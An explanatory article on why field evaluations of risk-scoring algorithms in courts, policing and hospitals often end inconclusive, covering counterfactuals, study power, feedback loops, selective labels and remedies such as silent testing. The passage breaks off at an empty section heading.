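# Why field evaluations of deployed decision algorithms so often end inconclusive

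## What a field evaluation tests, and what counts as inconclusive

A decision algorithm, or risk tool, is software that scores a case, usually for the risk of a bad outcome, to guide a decision about it. Judges see these scores when deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial. Police commanders use them to place patrols, child protection workers to choose which reports to investigate, and hospital staff to pick out patients who may be getting worse. Some tools are neural networks that produce a new score every few minutes. Others are little more than checklists. In *Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention, Post-Conviction Placements*, Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues (2019) reviewed tools used in courts, and every pretrial tool they found had 13 items or fewer. Juvenile probation services in all 50 US states have adopted tools of this kind, according to *Disparate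 Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments* (Lawson, Narkewicz and Vincent, 2024).

A field evaluation is a study of what a tool does in real use, rather than a test on stored data. Many field evaluations are inconclusive, meaning they don't establish whether using the tool made things better. Finding that a tool made no difference is a different result, and much harder to establish.

### From a score to an outcome

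Suppose police arrest a 24-year-old man for burglary. Before his bail hearing, a court officer enters his age, past convictions and missed court dates into a risk tool, which returns a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. Under the county's guidelines, a 4 means release with a weekly check-in. The judge reads the recommendation and the police report, hears the prosecutor for a few minutes, and sets bail at $5,000 instead. The man's family cannot raise the money, so he stays in jail, where he cannot miss his court date or commit a burglary. He might or might not have done either if the judge had released him.

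A decision algorithm is meant to improve outcomes through a series of steps: its score informs a decision, the decision leads to an action, and the action changes the outcome. *Balancing Promise and Caution in Pretrial Risk Assessments* (2020), by the US research organisation MDRC, divides the steps up to the decision into assessing the risk, turning it into a recommendation, and making the final decision, in which the judge also weighs the law and the facts of the case. The tool supplies only the score. The later steps depend on people and resources, and any step can fail. For example, a hospital at Duke University gave its case managers a list of patients at high risk of readmission, but staff could do something for only about a quarter of them because they lacked the resources and had no clear steps to take (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in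 Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, 2026).

### An accurate score can have no effect

Predictive accuracy is how well scores match later outcomes. The systematic review *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* concludes that risk assessment tools predict pretrial outcomes with acceptable accuracy. Whether using the scores improves outcomes is a separate question, as these invented figures for 1,000 defendants show.

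| Risk group | Defendants | Missed court, tool not in use | Missed court, tool in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 25 (5%) | 25 (5%) |
| Medium | 300 | 60 (20%) | 60 (20%) |
| High | 200 | 80 (40%) | 80 (40%) |
| All | 1,000 | 165 (16.5%) | 165 (16.5%) |

The score sorts defendants well, with those in the high group missing court eight times as often as those in the low group. Yet the total number of missed court dates is the same with the tool as without it. The judges may already have been able to tell from the file who was likely to miss court, or they may have ignored the score. They may also have followed it and ordered check-ins that don't improve attendance. The accuracy figures would be the same in all three cases.

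Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, describe a randomized trial in Danish emergency dispatch of software that listened for signs of cardiac arrest during calls. The software detected 85% of cases, but dispatchers often disregarded its alerts. Dispatchers who received the alerts recognised 93.7% of arrests, compared with 90.5% for those who did not, a difference that chance could explain.

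*Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu, 2020) works out how far stored data can go towards predicting a benefit. Hospital records from before an alert existed show how many of the patients the model would have flagged went on to suffer the bad outcome. The number of these patients, the true positives, is the most outcomes the alert could prevent, because an alert cannot help a patient it never flags. If the treatment that follows an alert multiplies every flagged patient's risk by the same factor, ρ, the number of outcomes prevented is (1 − ρ) times the number of true positives. With 100 true positives, the alert prevents 50 bad outcomes if ρ = 0.5 and none if ρ = 1. The old records supply the number of true positives but contain no information about ρ, since nobody in them received the treatment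 in response to an alert.

If the treatment works better for some patients than for others, stored data are not enough even to rank two models. Schuler and colleagues imagine two models that each catch 100 patients and miss 100. One mainly catches patients too ill to respond to treatment, and the other mainly catches patients who would respond. The second model is much more valuable, even though both are equally accurate.

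### The counterfactual

To say that a tool helped is to compare what happened with what would have happened to the same cases without it. That second, unseen history is the counterfactual. Statisticians write the two as potential outcomes. For each defendant, let Y(1) be the outcome if the tool is in use and Y(0) the outcome if it is not, with 1 for a missed court date and 0 for an appearance. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe it, because each hearing takes place only once, with the tool or without it. What a study can estimate is the average over many people:

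E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

where E stands for the expected value, or average. In the invented table it is 0.165 − 0.165 = 0. A negative number would mean fewer missed dates.

A study's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate, and defining it requires choosing which two conditions to compare. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) uses separate symbols in its bail example for whether the judge sees the score, what the judge decides, and what the defendant then does. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, compared hearings with and without a visible score, which measures the effect of giving judges the score. Comparing detained with released defendants measures the effect of detention instead. A county deciding whether to keep its tool needs to know the effect of giving judges the score, which it can't learn from the effect of detention.

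The average effect can also be near zero in a court where the tool changed many decisions, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Viljoen and colleagues found two studies in which using a tool was associated with less detention of low-risk defendants and more detention of high-risk ones.

### Ways to build the comparison

In a randomized trial, chance decides which cases get the tool. A hospital can run its alert software on every patient and suppress the alerts for a random half. The two halves then differ only by chance and by the alerts, so the outcomes in the suppressed half stand in for Y(0). Researchers can also randomize doctors, courtrooms or police districts. The systematic review *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (2024) describes a trial in Philadelphia that divided 20 areas of the city into four groups. One group got marked patrol cars in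 the places where software predicted crime, one got unmarked cars there, one had officers who were only told of the predictions, and one carried on as usual. Raji and Liu stress that randomizing single cases assumes that showing a judge a score in one case doesn't affect how the judge handles the next. But a judge who sees scores in only half of all hearings may disregard them throughout for the sake of consistency, and then the trial doesn't measure the effect of full adoption.

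A before-after comparison uses the period before launch to estimate what would have happened without the algorithm. The University of California, San Diego, introduced a model that warns nurses of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers compared the 705 days before the launch with the 145 days after it and found that the death rate among sepsis patients had fallen by 1.9 percentage points, Amusa and colleagues report. The model accounts for the whole drop only if nothing else that affects survival changed during those 850 days. Sometimes the problem is in the records. The Arnold Foundation reported less reoffending immediately after courts adopted its pretrial tool, the Public Safety Assessment. According to Viljoen and colleagues, Stevenson reanalyzed the data in 2018 and traced the drop to delays in case processing.

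The remaining option is to compare people or places that have the tool with others that do not, over the same period. An evaluation in Cardiff compared the city, which had a new violence-prevention strategy, with other British cities. National trends affect both groups, which removes one of the problems with a before-after study. But the places that adopt a tool are seldom a random selection. They may have more money, a reforming chief or a recent scandal. Researchers try to correct for this by matching each case to a similar one from the other group, often on a propensity score, which is the estimated probability that a case with those characteristics would get the tool. Matching can correct only for recorded characteristics.

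Whatever the design, the estimate has a margin of error, which researchers usually express as a 95% confidence interval. If the study were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. When planning a study, researchers can also calculate the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would usually find. By convention, "usually" means an 80% chance of detection at a 5% significance threshold, which makes the minimum detectable effect about 2.8 times the standard error of the estimate. Suppose the imagined county randomizes 1,000 defendants, 500 to each side, and 16.5% normally miss court. The standard error is about 2.3 percentage points and the minimum detectable effect is about 6.6 points. If the tool cut missed appearances from 16.5% to 13%, which most courts would welcome, the trial would fail to reach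 statistical significance about two times in three. With 10,000 defendants on each side, the minimum detectable effect falls to about 1.5 points.

### Four endings

Suppose that larger trial finds no difference, with an interval from one point below zero to one point above. This null result is informative because it rules out any effect big enough to justify much trouble or expense. Ceccarelli and colleagues report a real example, an American trial of software that prompted clinicians to offer the human papillomavirus vaccine to young adults who were due for it. Among 5,054 patients, 2.3% completed the course where the prompts were on and 2.2% where they were off. A rough calculation that assumes equal groups and independent patients puts the interval at about −0.7 to +0.9 points. The true interval is wider if patients of the same clinic resemble one another, but an increase of several points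 looks very unlikely.

An imprecise result looks similar in a headline because it is also "not significant". *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) reports a trial of software that searched health records for signs of undiagnosed dementia. When the software was used alone, the estimated odds ratio for a new diagnosis was 0.84, with an interval from 0.63 to 1.11, so the data are consistent with anything from a 37% fall in the odds to an 11% rise. This result doesn't show that the software makes no difference.

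Whether a result shows no effect or is inconclusive depends on the smallest effect that would matter. At Duke, an early-warning score for hospital patients produced 175,357 alerts in a year, and nurses ignored 86% of them. Amusa and colleagues describe the result as no impact on intensive-care transfers or deaths. At the academic hospital, the hazard ratio, which compares the rate of these events after the launch with the rate before it, was 0.94, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.05. That interval excludes a 20% reduction but not a 10% reduction, which most hospitals would want.

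In other evaluations, outcomes clearly changed but the cause is uncertain. Many American counties adopted risk tools for young offenders as part of the Juvenile Detention Alternatives Initiative, a reform programme that also expanded the alternatives to detention and brought agencies together. Viljoen and colleagues point out that when detention then fell, researchers could not tell how much of the fall was due to the tool. A similar problem arises with the child protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Occasionally the timing helps identify the cause. In Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, more defendants went free before trial after the county adopted a risk assessment, but MDRC found that most of the change came at a step before anyone had completed the assessment report. The report could therefore have had at most a small effect on judges, and the wider reform seems to explain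 the change.

The last ending is a clear result on an outcome that is a poor proxy for the real goal. One trial in the review by Ceccarelli and colleagues covered 288,832 clinical interactions and tested software that looks for diagnoses missing from patients' records. The software identified 4.6 times as many, far more than chance would explain. But clinicians accepted only 22.1% of its alerts, and later measures of the quality of care did not improve significantly. If the researchers had measured only the number of diagnoses, they would have reported a success. Courts have a similar problem because they generally measure new crime by new arrests, and MDRC notes that people in heavily policed neighbourhoods are arrested more often for the same behaviour.

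Only the informative null among these results settles whether the tool helped, provided the evaluation measured an outcome people care about. An imprecise result leaves the size of the effect uncertain, and often its direction. When the tool's effect can't be separated from that of a reform, the combined effect may be large and real, but the tool's share of it remains unknown. A result on a poor proxy outcome establishes only the tool's effect on that proxy.

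### How often evaluations end this way

Nobody appears to have compiled a census of field evaluations across courts, policing, child protection and medicine, or sorted a large set of them by the four endings above. There are a handful of systematic reviews, but each covers a single field and has its own rules for what to include.

Viljoen and colleagues searched for work on courts up to August 2017. They included any study of a tool in real practice that had a comparison group without one and measured detention, imprisonment or release. Of the 2,791 records they found, 22 studies qualified. One was randomized and 17 were before-after comparisons. Thirteen had a serious risk of bias, most often because the people assessed with the tool differed from those assessed without it. In 15 of the 22 studies, the tool was associated with less custody at some stage. When the reviewers pooled the studies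 with usable figures, they found 37% lower odds of custody and 15% lower odds of reoffending. Neither result remained statistically significant once they removed the studies at serious risk of bias. Five of the nine studies without a serious risk of bias still found reductions, so the results don't prove that the tools have no effect. The reviewers rated the strength of the evidence as low.

Lawson and colleagues found 21 articles on racial disparity published up to July 2023. Ten said that tools had not created or widened disparities, eight said that tools had reduced them, and three said that tools had made them worse. Few of the articles were of high quality, and the reviewers noted a particular lack of good studies that measured disparities both before and after a tool was introduced. Bechtel, Holsinger and colleagues (2017) searched for pretrial research of every kind and said the lack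 of rigorous work was possibly their most prominent finding.

Policing has a more basic shortage, because few studies test predictions in the field at all. *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* covers English-language studies from 2007 to September 2022 on tools that predict where crime will occur. It includes only tools that draw on more than one source of data, so it excludes programs that use only police crime records. Of its 161 studies, 155 used only stored data and six tested a prediction in the field. Three of those six checked whether crime had simply moved elsewhere. Five of the six reported some benefit, but that is weak evidence that inconclusive results are rare. The review warns that successes are more likely to be published, and for one of the five, a traffic-safety project in Nashville, it found no information on a control group. In Philadelphia, property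 crime fell by 31% under marked patrols, but the target areas had too few violent crimes to support a finding on violent crime either way. The sixth study, in Shreveport, Louisiana, compared three areas with three others and found no significant overall effect. Police departments' own records may be no more helpful. According to a 2026 R Street Institute overview, the inspector general of the Los Angeles police concluded that the data were insufficient to show whether the commercial program PredPol had reduced crime.

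Medicine gives the least support to the premise that field evaluations of decision algorithms often end inconclusive. Ceccarelli and colleagues counted 54 randomized trials of AI in real healthcare settings, in a search covering 2015 to January 2026. Forty were positive, nine neutral, four mixed and one negative. Han, Acosta and colleagues had earlier collected 86 trials in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, and most of those also reported improvements.

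However, these results are weaker evidence about risk tools than they seem. Of the 54 trials, 22 tested chatbots and similar programs that coach patients, and 17 tested software that reads images or signals, such as polyp detectors for colonoscopy. A polyp detector marks something that the doctor can check on the screen at once, so there are few steps between its output and the outcome. Only 15 trials concerned prediction or decision support, yet the published tally lists 16 verdicts for them. Several of the positive verdicts rest on intermediate results, such as how often doctors held a certain conversation or how much patients used an app. "Neutral" means only that the difference was not statistically significant, so it covers both informative nulls and imprecise results.

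Reviews of effects on patients are less favorable. Jain and colleagues searched publications from 2011 to 2025 for studies of AI tools that clinicians used in routine primary care, and found ten, six of them randomized. Two trials measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, and neither showed a benefit. Another 2026 review of the same field, *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, includes 11 studies, five of which report any patient-level results.

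The claim that field evaluations often end inconclusive therefore needs narrowing. For courts, it is truer of the evidence as a whole than of single studies, most of which reported a result that the reviewers then could not rely on. Policing has had too few field tests to estimate how often they end inconclusive. For medicine, the claim holds mainly for the final step, which is whether changed decisions improve patients' health.

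## How acting on a prediction alters the outcome used to judge it

A forecast that a patient will go into septic shock may bring a doctor to the bedside within minutes, and the shock may then never happen, whereas a forecast of rain has no effect on the rain. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses a contrast of this kind to explain why a hospital's prediction model can appear to deteriorate after launch. Once staff act on the scores, evaluators have to check those scores against a feedback-contaminated outcome, which is an outcome record that the tool, or the action it triggered, has altered. This contamination can make a useful tool look inaccurate or a harmful one look accurate.

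### When the action works

Suppose an alert flags 1,000 hospital patients, 30% of whom would have a dangerous event if nobody treated them. Staff act on 80% of the alerts, without regard to which patients are at greater risk, and treatment prevents half of the events among those treated. Of the 300 expected events, 240 would have occurred in treated patients, and treatment prevents 120 of them. The hospital therefore records 180 events, affecting 18% of the flagged patients. Another 180 events occur among 9,000 unflagged patients.

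| | Nobody acts on the alert | Staff act on the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Events among 1,000 flagged patients | 300 (30%) | 180 (18%) |
| Events among 9,000 unflagged patients | 180 (2%) | 180 (2%) |
| All events | 480 | 360 |
| Sensitivity (share of events that were in flagged patients) | 62.5% | 50% |

The alert has prevented a quarter of all events, but by the usual measures it has become a worse predictor. It also appears to overestimate risk, because it predicted a 30% risk for these patients and only 18% had the event. If another hospital installs the same alert and its staff ignore it, sensitivity stays at 62.5%. A manager who compared the two hospitals on accuracy alone would prefer the one where the alert prevented no events. Balcarcel and colleagues call a model like the first hospital's a victim of its own success, and advise hospitals to measure how often clinicians follow a model's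 recommendations before concluding that it has failed.

A little algebra shows why the records can't settle the matter. Let p be the flagged patients' risk without treatment, a the share of alerts that staff act on, and e the share of events that treatment prevents. The recorded rate is then

q = p(1 − ae)

which here is 0.30 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.18. The hospital knows q, and it can find a in its logs, but p and e are both unknown. It would record the same 18% if the true risk were 22.5% and treatment prevented a quarter of events, or if the true risk were 18% and treatment did nothing. Accuracy figures from before the launch can supply p, but only if the patients and the rest of their care have stayed the same.

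### Retraining on the altered records

Developers periodically retrain models on recent data to keep them accurate. Suppose this hospital sends an alert whenever the predicted risk is above 20%. A model retrained on the post-launch records predicts an 18% risk for patients of this type, so it stops flagging them. Staff who had relied on the alert no longer treat these patients early, and the number of events among them returns to 300. The next retrained model predicts a 30% risk, and the alerts resume. Each model fits its training records, but those records reflect the care patients received under the previous model.

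The same error can occur before any algorithm is in use, because ordinary care also changes outcomes. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that estimated the risk of death among patients in hospital with pneumonia. Its developers hoped that doctors could safely treat low-risk patients at home. The model rated patients with asthma as low-risk because in the past they had often received intensive hospital care and done well. Sending them home would have taken away the care that made their risk low.

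Adding treatment to the model as one more predictor does not solve this. Van Geloven and colleagues give the example of PREDICT, a model of heart disease risk built from the records of more than 400,000 New Zealanders. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure pills, it estimates a five-year risk of 11%. If the user changes the entry to say she takes no pills, the estimate drops to 8%. The pills are very unlikely to be raising her risk. People who take them have often had high blood pressure for years, and the model has no record of that history.

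### When the action causes the event, or puts it on record

Withholding treatment because of a prediction can make the prediction come true. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that guides the use of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Doctors do not offer ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After a few years of such decisions, developers retrain the model, and it now predicts a 0% chance for such patients. Its accuracy for them looks excellent. Better machines may have raised their chances in the meantime, but hospitals would have no record of it, since none of these patients received ECMO. This is an example of selective labels, in which records exist only for cases that received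 one particular decision. Balcarcel and colleagues do not estimate how often this happens in real hospitals.

Sometimes acting on a prediction changes the patient's record but not their health. Under the commonly used Sepsis-3 definition, a patient has sepsis if organs are failing and there is a suspected infection. Researchers can't observe suspicion directly, so they infer it from orders for antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for microbes. Suppose an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient whose kidneys are failing for a reason other than infection. The patient then counts as a sepsis case that the alert predicted correctly. Without the alert, the doctor might have ordered neither, and the same prediction would have counted as a false alarm.

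Successful prevention lowers measured accuracy, while self-fulfilling predictions and extra recording raise it. When all three occur in the same hospital, an evaluator who sees only the net result cannot tell whether the measured accuracy is too high or too low.

### Sepsis alerts and what clinicians already suspect

A score can also look accurate because it draws on signs that staff have already noticed the problem. The best evidence concerns a sepsis model from Epic, which sells patient-record software to hospitals. Hundreds of American hospitals have used the model, which recalculates each patient's score several times an hour.

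Most studies of it report the AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. In the invented example above, where the only scores are "flagged" and "not flagged", the AUC falls from 0.78 to 0.71 once staff act on the alert.

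*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model's AUC was 0.63, far below what Epic had reported. At the alert threshold, it flagged 18% of all hospitalizations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time (7% of all those with sepsis), the patients an alert had the best chance of helping. Part of the disagreement with Epic was about how to identify sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explained that Epic had used billing codes, which they considered too imprecise.

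Successful treatment is unlikely to explain the low figure, because the researchers left out hospitalizations in which the model could have sent staff an alert. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) report this exclusion in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, their study of 77,582 hospitalizations at the same hospital. They measured how well the model performed before clinicians had shown any sign of suspecting sepsis. They counted the first order for any of the following as a sign: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The model's measured performance depends heavily on which of its scores the evaluation includes.

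| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the first sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of hospitalizations, and patients the model flagged before clinicians suspected anything were no more likely than average to have it. The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, and Kamran and colleagues conclude that much of its apparent accuracy came from clinicians' judgement.

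The researchers also built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Predicting earlier is harder for any model because less data is available. The AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15 and that of the comparison model by 0.09, so clinicians' suspicions probably account for only part of the decline. *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported Epic's response that several organizations had used the model in different workflows and had published evidence of better patient outcomes. The model may have improved outcomes, since a late alert can still speed up a slow response, but accuracy studies don't measure whether it does.

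Timing was also poor in two county emergency departments in 2023, where *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a median warning time of zero minutes. A model that warns before the official onset may still be late. In a survey reported in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition.

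Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. The AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, so this version seems to depend much less on what clinicians already know than the first did.

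The model's alerts were live during the study, and the researchers warn that the alerts may have changed when and how often doctors ordered the cultures and antibiotics used to define sepsis, which would inflate the model's measured accuracy. They give two reasons to think the problem is small. The rate of sepsis did not change significantly after the new version went live, and the hospitals were already using alerts from the old version, so the workflow stayed the same.

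Neither reason is fully convincing. The number of recorded cases can stay constant while more of them come from flagged patients and fewer from unflagged ones, which is enough to raise the AUC. The earlier sepsis rate also came from hospitals where the old alerts were already influencing orders, so it doesn't show what the rate would be without alerts.

Better evidence comes from hospitals that ran the new version silently, recording its scores without showing them to staff. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals. The AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89, well within the range from the live study, so the live alerts probably did not inflate accuracy by much. Changing the definition of sepsis affected the AUC more. For the same patients and scores,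 it was 0.94 under the definition American hospitals use for quality reporting and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance.

Limiting the analysis to scores from before the first lactate order lowered the Sepsis-3 figure to 0.75. The corresponding drop in the live study was at most 0.02. The difference may be partly due to which patients remained in the comparison. In the analysis by Dutta and colleagues, the AUC fell while a measure that depends on sepsis prevalence rose, which suggests that the pool of patients had changed.

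Even when a model runs silently, its measured performance depends on what evaluators count. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analysed 31,951 hospitalizations in three Boston-area hospitals where the new version also ran silently. The AUC was 0.86 when they counted each hospitalization once, but 0.62 when they assessed the predictions hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. There were six false alerts for every true one by the first method and 24 by the second.

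The higher figure overstates performance because the method uses knowledge of the outcome, which a nurse receiving alerts one at a time does not have. For a patient who developed sepsis, it takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores false alarms from earlier in the stay. For everyone else, it takes the highest score of the whole stay. Patients without sepsis also had little time to set off a false alarm, because their median stay was under five hours, compared with almost seven days for those with sepsis.

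The 0.62 is unusually low, though. The two other studies of this version also assessed single predictions, and most of their AUCs were around 0.8. Tuttle and colleagues used a model that nobody had adjusted to local patients. They also calculated the AUC separately for each hour since admission and averaged the results, so the model's score did not benefit from the fact that most sepsis appears soon after arrival.

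They then simulated the common hospital practice of muting further alerts for eight hours after one goes off. The AUC fell to 0.53 because early false alarms had muted later alerts that would have been correct. In real use, an alert that leads to treatment would also change the patient's later blood pressure and test results, and so every later score. Schuler and colleagues point out that stored data recorded after the first alert would have fired are therefore a poor guide to what a live system would encounter.

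### When the police produce the outcome record

A police department that uses a risk tool also makes the arrests often used to judge the tool. In March 2013 the Chicago police placed 426 people on a Strategic Subjects List. To predict who would be murdered next, a model had scored people with arrest records higher if people arrested alongside them, or the associates of those people, had later been killed. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), of the research organisation RAND, evaluated the pilot in *Predictions put into practice*. The police were unwilling to randomize, so the researchers used propensity scores to weight a comparison group of similar people who were not on the list.

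Over the following year, people on the list were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. This could mean that the list provoked violence. It could equally mean that listed people committed no more shootings than they otherwise would have, but the police were quicker to arrest them. In that case, the program may have helped to solve crimes, or it may have led officers to arrest people whose names they recognized, whether or not they were guilty.

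Saunders and colleagues favour the second reading. Police told them that officers searched the list for possible suspects after a shooting. The researchers also tried to use the dates of the shootings, since being listed cannot cause a shooting that happened before the list existed. But the records dated the shooting for only five of the nine arrests of listed people. Four of those five shootings came after the list, a proportion similar to that in the unweighted comparison group. The 2.88 estimate is also based on just nine people in one group and five in the other, and its standard error implies an interval of roughly 1.2 to 6.7.

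Murders and gunshot wounds are a better test, because they usually come to light whether or not the victim's name is on a list. The study found no significant difference on these outcomes. CEBCP's *Individuals*, an entry in a catalogue of policing research, rates it "No evidence of effect", but the result is imprecise. The estimate for being shot was about 20% lower for people on the list, with an interval from roughly 63% lower to 75% higher. The list had also led to little preventive work. Commanders had almost no guidance on what to do with the names, and in more than two-thirds of the presentations that the researchers observed at police management meetings, nobody mentioned the list. The result is inconclusive about the list as the police used it, and is even weaker evidence of what a serious prevention program could have done with the same names.

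Arrests are also a poor test of such a list's accuracy. A 2016 post on the blog mathbabe, *Chicago's "Heat List" predicts arrests, doesn't protect people or deter crime*, objected that the police were arresting scores of people on their lists and then citing, as proof of accuracy, the share of arrested people who had been listed. According to Saunders and colleagues, the developers of the Chicago model later said that 29% of the 400 highest-ranked people in an improved version had become involved in gun violence within 18 months. If "involved" includes people arrested for shootings, some of that 29% may reflect arrests by officers who had consulted the list.

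Predictions about where crime will occur can also alter the records used to judge them. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied a published place-prediction algorithm to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. A national survey suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the police records were concentrated in a few neighbourhoods, and the algorithm directed patrols back to them. Lum and Isaac then assumed that patrols would record 20% more crime wherever they went. When they added those extra records to the algorithm's input, its predictions for the same neighbourhoods rose further.

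Danielle Ensign, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues worked out the mathematics in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018). Suppose one patrol covers two districts, A and B. Each day it goes to A with probability p, equal to A's share of all crimes recorded so far, and otherwise to B. If it finds a crime with probability λ_A in A and λ_B in B, the expected number of new records per day is pλ_A in A and (1 − p)λ_B in B. If crime is equally common in both districts but A starts with 60 of the first 100 records, A's expected share stays at 60% however long the patrols continue. If crime is even slightly more common in A, so that λ_A is, say, 10% and λ_B is 9%, A's share moves towards 100%.

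Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction, which is to discard a larger share of the records from the district that gets more patrols. If the department keeps a record from A with probability 1 − p and one from B with probability p, the expected additions become p(1 − p)λ_A and p(1 − p)λ_B. Their ratio is λ_A to λ_B, the true ratio of crime, regardless of where the patrols have been.

These papers show that the loop is possible but don't measure it in any police department. The simple two-district version assumes that every record comes from a patrol, but victims report many burglaries and car thefts. Ensign and colleagues found that such reports weaken the loop without removing it.

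Extra recording can also hide a real benefit. Suppose a district has 100 crimes a month and the police record half of them. New patrols prevent ten crimes and raise the recorded share to 55%. Recorded crime falls only from 50 to 49.5, so the patrols appear to have had almost no effect. Randomizing the patrols would not fix this, because the extra recording happens only where the patrols go.

### Remedies and their limits

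One remedy is to use an outcome that the tool's users do not record themselves. Victim surveys can replace arrests, deaths can replace diagnoses, and in child protection, hospital records of injuries can replace the agency's own findings. This addresses extra recording but not prevention, because a death that treatment prevented does not appear in the death register either. Prevention therefore still distorts any check of the score's accuracy, but in a trial that compares hospitals with and without the tool, it is the effect researchers want to measure. Independent outcomes also tend to be rare, which makes estimates imprecise. For example, only three of the 426 people on the Chicago list were killed during the year.

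Another approach is to build a model that predicts what would happen under a stated treatment decision. An ordinary model estimates the average outcome for patients with characteristics X under whatever care they received. In potential-outcomes notation, a causal risk model instead estimates E[Y(0) | X], where Y(0) is now the outcome if nobody treats the patient. It can estimate the risk with treatment in the same way. Developers could then retrain the model on post-launch data without mistaking treated patients for safe ones.

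Treated and untreated patients are hard to compare because somebody chose whom to treat. In the worked example, staff acted on 800 of the 1,000 alerts without regard to risk, so the event rate among the 200 patients they passed over is the true untreated risk, 30%. Real staff are more likely to pass over patients who look well. Suppose those 200 have a risk of only 15%. The other 800 then account for 270 of the 300 events expected without treatment, and treatment prevents 135 of them. Events now occur in 16.9% of treated patients and 15% of untreated ones, so treatment appears slightly harmful even though it halved the risk. A causal model can correct for this only if the records contain whatever made those 200 patients look well.

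*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes models of heart disease risk fitted to the records of four million people in Britain. When a patient starts blood pressure pills, their blood pressure is lower at the next check-up. A model that uses the lower reading and also subtracts the known benefit of the pills counts the same benefit twice. The paper's models avoid this by continuing to use the reading from before the pills. This approach requires developers to know which factors affect which, and to take the size of each treatment's effect from other research. Decades of trials can supply that for blood pressure pills, but nobody yet knows the effect of acting on a new sepsis alert or a police list.

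The most direct remedy is to keep some cases in which nobody acts on the score. Running a model silently before launch does this for every patient, but it delays the launch, and the results become outdated as patients and care change. Silent testing is also hard once staff rely on the alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions of Epic's model silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

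After launch, a hospital can instead suppress the alert for a random sample of the patients it would have flagged. In the worked example, a sample of 100 would have an event rate of about 30% (95% interval 21% to 39%), compared with 18% among the other flagged patients. Even this small sample would be good evidence that the alert prevents events. But 12 patients in the sample would be expected to have an event that the alert would have prevented, and the hospital could not have known beforehand whether that number was 12 or zero.

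## Outcomes that nobody observes

Bail decisions produce selective labels because court records show what released defendants did, but not what detained defendants would have done if released. Unlike contamination, which alters the record of an outcome, this problem leaves no record to correct.

The gap affects any attempt to judge bail decisions. A court can reduce rearrests by detaining more people, so a fall in rearrests after it adopts a risk tool doesn't show that its decisions improved. To determine whether they did, an evaluator needs to know how many of the detained people would not have been rearrested if released.

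### What the records leave open

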